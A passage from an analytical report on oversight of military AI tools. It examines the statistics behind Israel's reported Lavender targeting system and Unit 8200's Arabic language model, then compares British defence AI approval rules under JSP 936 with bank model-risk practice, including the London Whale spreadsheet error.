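The officers' timelines also don't fully match. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war. Another said the list of people to track grew to tens of thousands some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. People who worked in different rooms often remember events differently, but these discrepancies make any death toll calculated from the list unreliable. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use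 of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

### What 90% accuracy means for 37,000 names

The officers said only that the sample contained several hundred people. If it contained 300 and Lavender was right about 270, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 300) = 0.90 ± 0.034

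or roughly 87% to 93%. On a list of 37,000 names, 90% accuracy means about 3,700 errors, and the interval runs from about 2,500 to 5,000.

A sample of 3,000 would have narrowed the interval to between 89% and 91%, but the best estimate would still have been 3,700 errors. The actual sample was large enough to show that the error rate was high, and if the officers are right, the army learned this and went ahead.

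If Lavender was right about 33,300 people, it wrongly marked 3,700 of the roughly 2.27 million others, or about one in 600. An engineer could have described the same result as correctly leaving 99.8% of non-militants off the list, which sounds excellent. Any tool that rates a whole population can have a very low false-alarm rate and still produce thousands of false alarms.

The number of people killed by mistake could be lower or higher than the 3,700 errors, because the military didn't attack everyone on the list and a strike on one wrongly marked man could kill his whole family. The sample check also covered only whether Lavender had picked the right person, not whether he was at home. Abraham reports that other software tracked targets to their houses, and officers said that bombs sometimes hit a house while the target was elsewhere. If Lavender and the tracking software were each right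 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, only 81% of strikes would have hit a house with a militant inside.

The people who graded the sample may have made some of the same mistakes as Lavender. If they relied on the same phone records, they could also have mistaken a militant's brother for the militant. They would have needed a separate source, such as an informant or a captured membership list, to find such errors.

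### Why the sample could not vouch for later lists

A sample represents only the list it was drawn from. If officers later lower the rating threshold, they add people from outside that list, who are more likely to be civilians because their ratings are lower. The figures below are invented to illustrate the size of the effect.

| Group | Names | Militants | Others | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
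| Rated 90 or above, which the staff sampled | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Rated 80 to 89, which officers added later | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60% |
| The longer list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76% |

Officers who remembered the sample would still think Lavender was wrong 10% of the time, but it would be wrong almost 25% of the time on the longer list and about 40% of the time for the people they had just added.

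Changing the definition of a militant would have a similar effect without changing any ratings. The graders reportedly checked whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. The IDF's legal definition is narrower and requires membership of an armed group or direct participation in fighting. Suppose 30 of the 270 people the graders counted as correctly identified were unarmed police or civil defence workers. Under the IDF's definition, Lavender would have been right about 240 of the 300 people in the sample, or 80%, and a list of 37,000 would have contained about 7,400 errors.

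An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He thought this made the tool more likely to mark civilians whose communication patterns resembled theirs.

The data also changed as people fled, lost their phones or lent them to relatives. A phone number that led to the right man in October could have led to his cousin by November.

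The unit could have addressed this by taking a new sample whenever the threshold, definition or data changed. Checking 300 cases at half an hour each takes 150 hours. It should have sampled the names just above the threshold separately, because those are the most doubtful and a sample of the whole list may contain few of them. Sampling would not have settled whether one error in ten was acceptable. Commanders and lawyers needed to decide that before they saw the result.

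### Evidence and assessments since the first reports

Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. It warned that the tools could lead Israeli forces to violate the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing the Washington Post's investigation, reported that senior IDF officers debated the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether anyone scrutinized the recommendations enough, which suggests that Abraham's six sources weren't the only ones with doubts.

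Outside experts don't all describe Lavender the same way. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, says the reporting indicates that Lavender and Gospel, a tool for marking buildings, help combine intelligence into target profiles. That is closer to the IDF's description than to the popular picture of a machine that picks targets alone. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Any such finding made without access to the tool depends heavily on the accuracy of the officers' account.

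The largest body of new testimony is in Abraham and Szor's documentary *'NAZA'* (2026), presented in September. The title is the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. According to NAZA Documentary, a website about the film, 24 intelligence officers appear in it. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* describes them as anonymous and reports their allegation that civilian casualties were built into targeting decisions.

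Twenty-four witnesses would be much stronger evidence than six, but Abraham made both the film and the original report, and some of the officers may appear in both. According to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the IDF rejected the film's claims, denying that it let AI select targets, approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths or ignored the results of strikes. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses knew first-hand about the decisions they describe. It is reasonable to raise this doubt about witnesses who report what commanders decided, but less so about an officer who describes how long he himself spent on each name.

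In a commentary for +972, Ben Daniel argues that a human signature on each strike reveals very little once a military approves targets by the thousand. Ben Daniel accuses Israel of genocide and has contributed to +972's investigations, so the commentary is not a neutral assessment. But the statistical part of the argument is sound. An officer who reviews one name at a time can't tell that a tenth of the list is wrong, so somebody has to measure the error rate of the whole list.

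By early December 2026, no official inquiry appeared to have published findings on Lavender's accuracy or on how analysts used it.

### Unit 8200's language model

Unit 8200 has also been building a language model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that three Israeli security sources confirmed the project. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words. The project's existence is better documented than most claims about Lavender, because Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as its leader, described it at a public conference in Tel Aviv in 2024.

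According to Sayedoff, the military set up a team soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but existing models couldn't handle spoken Arabic dialects. OpenAI had also refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it install the model on an internal offline system. After October 2023, reservists from technology companies brought the missing skills. The unit's own model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the military had begun to use it.

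Officers could ask such a model about particular people, such as whether two of them had ever met. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees on the project during their reserve duty, warned that models of this kind often give answers that make no sense. Current models are better, but even a 1% false-alarm rate would add about 100 wrong names if officers asked which of 10,000 residents had met a wanted man and only 20 had.

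Unit 8200 already uses smaller models in the West Bank. One scans data for Palestinians whose words suggest "troublemaking". Commanders can also read translated intercepts without going through the unit's language specialists. Intelligence sources were more concerned about the number of arrests these models make possible than about their accuracy. One source said that sometimes "it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month".

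Arrests are easier to reverse than air strikes, but they may reveal just as little about the unit's mistakes. The military can hold people in administrative detention for six months at a time, without charge or trial, on evidence it doesn't disclose. If no court tests the evidence, a wrongful arrest may never be recorded as an error, and the unit can't use its arrests to measure how often the model is wrong. The IDF didn't answer specific questions about the model, saying only that professionals lead a "rigorous process" for any use of technological tools, to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

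## Review in proportion to risk in British defence and in banks

Members of the military that built Lavender apparently decided that it was accurate enough to use. The British Ministry of Defence and large American banks also let local teams build their own tools, but they expect people outside the team to examine the ones that could do the most harm. A program that formats leave notices gets a quick local check at most, while one that helps aim weapons may need a minister's approval.

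### Who approves a British tool

The British rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They apply to everyone in the ministry and the armed forces who develops or uses AI, whether in combat or in an office. Each main part of defence, such as the Army or the Royal Air Force, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who ensures that its AI projects get suitable assurance. The executive board of each part must also submit a yearly report on its AI, with evidence that auditors can examine, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants.

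A team begins with an ethical risk assessment, which combines how bad a failure would be with how likely it is. The resulting rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
| --- | --- |
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that covers all of defence, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate to its ordinary local processes |

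A project's ethical risk can send it to the most senior level of review even if it costs far too little to qualify otherwise. This matters for unit-built tools, which often cost almost nothing. Weapons and "novel and contentious" uses get special attention, and the Ministry of Defence's AI policy unit must see them if the risk is high enough.

Suppose a maintenance sergeant in a British battalion builds an agent that lists which trucks can be driven. The directive would require the sergeant to record the risk assessment and repeat it if the agent's purpose changed materially, for example from use in weekly meetings to use in convoys. It also requires a list of the hazards that AI adds, a description of the conditions the agent is meant for, and performance targets. The sergeant must show that the agent meets those targets, with greater confidence if a failure could do more harm. Anyone who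 reads the truck list must be able to see that AI helped to make it.

The directive sets no maximum error rate but suggests that a tool may be acceptable if it is no riskier than the person or software it replaces. That standard is sensible, but to apply it the battalion would first have to measure how often its staff list a broken truck as ready, which it has probably never done.

For machine learning, the directive also requires verification data that a separate team can use to test the model. A battalion has no such team, but a project that can't meet a requirement may depart from it after assessing and managing the extra risk. The ministry calls the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state". This is realistic for a new policy, but it gives a busy commander considerable room to delay meeting them.

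### Small tools, experiments and the risk that remains

The British directive covers research at every stage of maturity, including experiments, with effort in proportion to risk. A British equivalent of NIPRGPT would therefore have needed a risk assessment before 700,000 people tried it. When developers hand a tool to another organisation for daily use, that organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk. This requirement works less well for a tool that spreads informally, because there may never be a handover.

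The directive does not cover public search engines, predictive text on phones, or common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the material they produce carries little risk. It does cover language models in personnel applications, so a British version of the promotion adviser VECTOR would have needed an assessment. It should also cover the truck agent, because the agent serves a specific military need. But a sergeant who built the agent in an ordinary office program might consider it low-risk office work and never open the directive. The builder therefore judges the risk before anyone assigns a rating.

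The rating also depends on what the ministry calls residual risk, the risk left if all the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose an agent gives the wrong load limit for 5% of bridges, and an engineer checks every answer. If the engineer catches 95% of the errors, one bridge in 400 ends up with a wrong limit. If the engineer is tired and catches only half, one in 40 does, and a builder who assumed the 95% rate will have reported a tenth of the risk that tank crews face.

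Assessors have good reason to count safeguards, because a tool with a careful checker is safer than one without. Rating every tool as if nobody checked it would send routine logistics software to ministers. But assessors should have evidence that a safeguard works, such as a test with planted errors, because a formal safeguard can be as cursory as the Israeli officer's 20-second check of each name.

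### What British defence reported after a year

By October 2025, 17 organisations had a RAISO, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). More than half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry said the whole effort was at "a formative stage". RAISOs do not test or certify tools, and local teams manage most of the risks.

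Every RAISO reported that the biggest problem was a lack of qualified people. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) had already noted that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets had to allow for training, skills and technical assurance.

Some organisations have appointed working-level AI officers who report incidents and pass difficult cases up to the RAISO, much as a unit's safety officer does. This practice would suit unit-built tools particularly well. The ministry calls it a model for success but doesn't say how many units have such an officer.

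The ministry's report doesn't state how many tools received each rating, how many projects were stopped, or any error rates. It draws on the organisations' own statements, so it has the same weakness as the survey answers that GAO collected in the United States. Outsiders can't check its conclusion that local management of ethical risk varies but is appropriate. They also can't see how teams work out their ratings, because the risk assessment toolkit isn't public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards for defence teams.

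Evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the rules rather than particular tools. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's text in June and found eight areas where teams are likely to have trouble applying it. These include deciding how much evidence is enough and managing how people work with AI, according to a summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says the duty to monitor AI in use has not yet led to specific contract terms. Without such terms, a supplier might replace a model and not tell the battalion whose agent depends on it. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of what evidence the ministry expects.

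### How banks check models that their own desks build

Traders have built their own models and spreadsheets for decades, often because they needed an answer before a central department could supply one. A bank might use a model to estimate how many borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance on the risks of relying on such models. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 11-7, and the OCC published it as *Bulletin 2011-12*.

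Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They need an incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to make somebody act. If a sergeant asks a friend in the next company to review a tool, the friend may be honest and skilled but unable to stop a colonel from using it if it is bad.

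A bank keeps an inventory of its models, much like the registry that Joyce proposes for the Army, and sorts them into tiers by how much damage an error could do. Validators who did not build a model check whether its theory and data make sense (the regulators' term is "conceptual soundness") and compare its estimates with what later happened ("outcomes analysis"). Models in the top tier get the most scrutiny. The bank keeps monitoring each model after approving it. Bank Director's *Move Your Model Risk Management From Policy to Practice* recommends fully validating every model at fixed intervals and choosing validators with enough standing to confront the developers.

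Large banks don't seem to publish how many models and validators they have, so it is hard to tell how much work the tiers save or whether the validators keep up.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the main ideas of the old and is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A model's materiality now depends on how much business depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

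A bank can also use a model before validation if the need is urgent, provided it tells users about the limitations and adds controls such as limits on use. Similarly, a battalion that urgently needed the truck agent could use it for one convoy while a mechanic inspected every truck it picked.

Ignoring the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents, as does the Pentagon's manual on realistic tests of AI. Leung (2026), in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, reported in May that the regulators would separately request information about AI models. Banks have 15 years of experience validating statistical models, but their regulators have not yet written comparable guidance for the kind of tool that soldiers mostly build.

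### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty risk model in its chief investment office less than a year after SR 11-7 came out. The office held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose payouts depend on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind its biggest positions the London Whale.

The office measured its risk partly by value at risk, a loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 5%. In late 2011 and early 2012, a specialist in London worked on a new model for calculating it. The model used a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data from one to the next by hand. In an email on 23 January 2012, the trader to whom the specialist reported told him to keep up the pressure for approval, according to the bank's later report as quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly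 The Result Of An Error*.

The bank's independent reviewers noticed the spreadsheets and called the process "error prone" and "not easily scalable", according to ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013). The bank approved the model anyway at the end of January. The office's calculated risk fell by half overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which summarizes the US Senate's investigation.

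One cause was a mistake in a formula. The spreadsheet should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, dividing by the average of 105 gives 9.5%, while dividing by the sum of 210 gives 4.8%. The error made the market look about half as volatile wherever the formula applied. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) confirms that it lowered the value at risk. The bank's report could not establish by how much. It was unclear whether the error affected the calculation for every instrument, and changes in how closely prices moved together (correlation) would have offset part of its effect.

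The traders had built most of their positions by 23 March, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012). The bank found the errors in May and went back to the old model. The finance magazine *CFO* put its eventual loss at $6.2 billion.

The traders, not the formula, chose to enlarge the portfolio. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale A* (Zeissler, Ikeda and Metrick, 2014) explains that in December 2011, before the bank approved the new model, its two most senior executives had told the office to shrink the portfolio. The bank also had warnings besides value at risk. Another model indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, which proved about right, but a risk manager called the figure "garbage". By February, other risk measures had risen to about 270% of what the bank allowed, and the head of the office agreed to raise the limit.

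A correct formula would have made the danger harder to ignore, and it might have forced a decision while the positions were smaller. But managers had already dismissed one accurate warning and could have dismissed another. The error probably made the loss bigger, though nobody can say by how much. The bank's own task force put much of the blame on people, finding that the office's judgment was poor and that scrutiny had not kept up as the trades became more complex.

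The bank had a stake in how its report described these events. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the report an inside job that went easy on the chief executive. *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* reports that the Senate's investigators were harsher, finding that the office had used its risk models to give its traders more freedom and reduce the capital the bank had to hold. If so, the people who had built the model benefited from its low risk figure and had little reason to look for a mistake in it.

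The bank's review partly worked, which is the most uncomfortable detail for unit-built tools. Reviewers outside the trading desk spotted the manual process that made mistakes likely. They had the competence expected under SR 11-7, but not enough influence to delay the model until someone fixed the problem.

### What a military unit can copy from a bank

Outside supervisors eventually forced changes at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the OCC imposed formal orders, which the bank promised to carry out. Few military units have a comparable outside supervisor. A RAISO belongs to the organisation whose tools need assurance, and its board reports to an official in the same ministry. The ministry's ethics panel includes outside critics, but its job is to advise on policy. The Pentagon's independent test office reports to Congress, but it has too few people to look at unit-built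 tools.

Banks also find out sooner when a model is wrong. Suppose a bank defines value at risk as the loss that a portfolio should exceed on 5% of trading days, which is 12 or 13 days in a year of 250. If a model gives only half the true figure, and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the model's figure on about 51 days. A validator who only counted those days would have strong evidence of a problem within a few months.

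The truck agent produces evidence of this kind every morning, but an agent that summarizes intelligence reports doesn't, and neither did Lavender. Somebody has to check a random sample of such tools' output against a separate source.

| What banks usually have | What a unit often has | A partial substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisors who can order changes | A commander who wants the tool | An inspector from another command who can suspend it |
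| Long records of markets and loans | A new place and an enemy who adapts | New tests before each deployment |
| Gains and losses every day | Errors that nobody sees | A random sample that people check by hand |

Market data can change suddenly in a crisis, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. But a bank can usually survive a bad model. JPMorgan still made a record profit of $21.3 billion in 2012, according to its *Third Consecutive Year of Record Net Income*. Its regulators could therefore issue guidance that accepts some failures, whereas a commander can't make up for a strike on the wrong house with good results elsewhere.

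The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess risk across all their models, including models that share data, assumptions or methods. This approach suits military platforms better than rating each tool individually, because agents that share a language model could each deserve a minor rating and still all fail together. The office that runs the platform should therefore rate the shared model separately.

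### When builders rate their own tools

Tiered review saves reviewers' time and gives builders a reason to keep tools simple. A sergeant who wants to avoid a long review can leave out medical records or have a person approve each message, either of which makes the tool safer.

The main objection is that builders will underrate the risk of their tools. Some will not have thought of the worst case, and a low rating lets a British team avoid review by a defence-wide committee, much as a low risk figure let JPMorgan's traders take more risk. In compliance documents for British defence buyers, the supplier NOVA (2026) rated its own product "moderate", the highest rating that an organisation can approve by itself. That may well be correct, as the product handles only the lowest level of classified material, but a buyer cannot tell from the rating alone.

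Builders still have to take part because they know best what the tool does. It would be better for them to describe its data, users and possible consequences, and for somebody else to assign the rating when any answer looks serious.

An organisation can also measure how often builders rate tools wrongly. Suppose builders have rated 10,000 tools as minor, and 200 of them (2%) deserve a higher rating. Reviewers re-rate a random 300, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. They can expect to find about six rated too low, and the chance of finding none is only 0.2% (0.98^300).

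That leaves about 194 others in use. To find more of them, the reviewers would have to look at what the six had in common. If four of the six read personnel files, the platform could send every minor-rated tool that reads personnel files to a reviewer.

The organisation also has to decide what happens to a builder who rated a tool's risk too low. Requiring an outside rating for that unit's next few tools seems about right, because it takes some of the unit's time without ending anyone's career. A much harsher penalty might lead soldiers to move their tools to private phones and laptops, where reviewers could not sample them.
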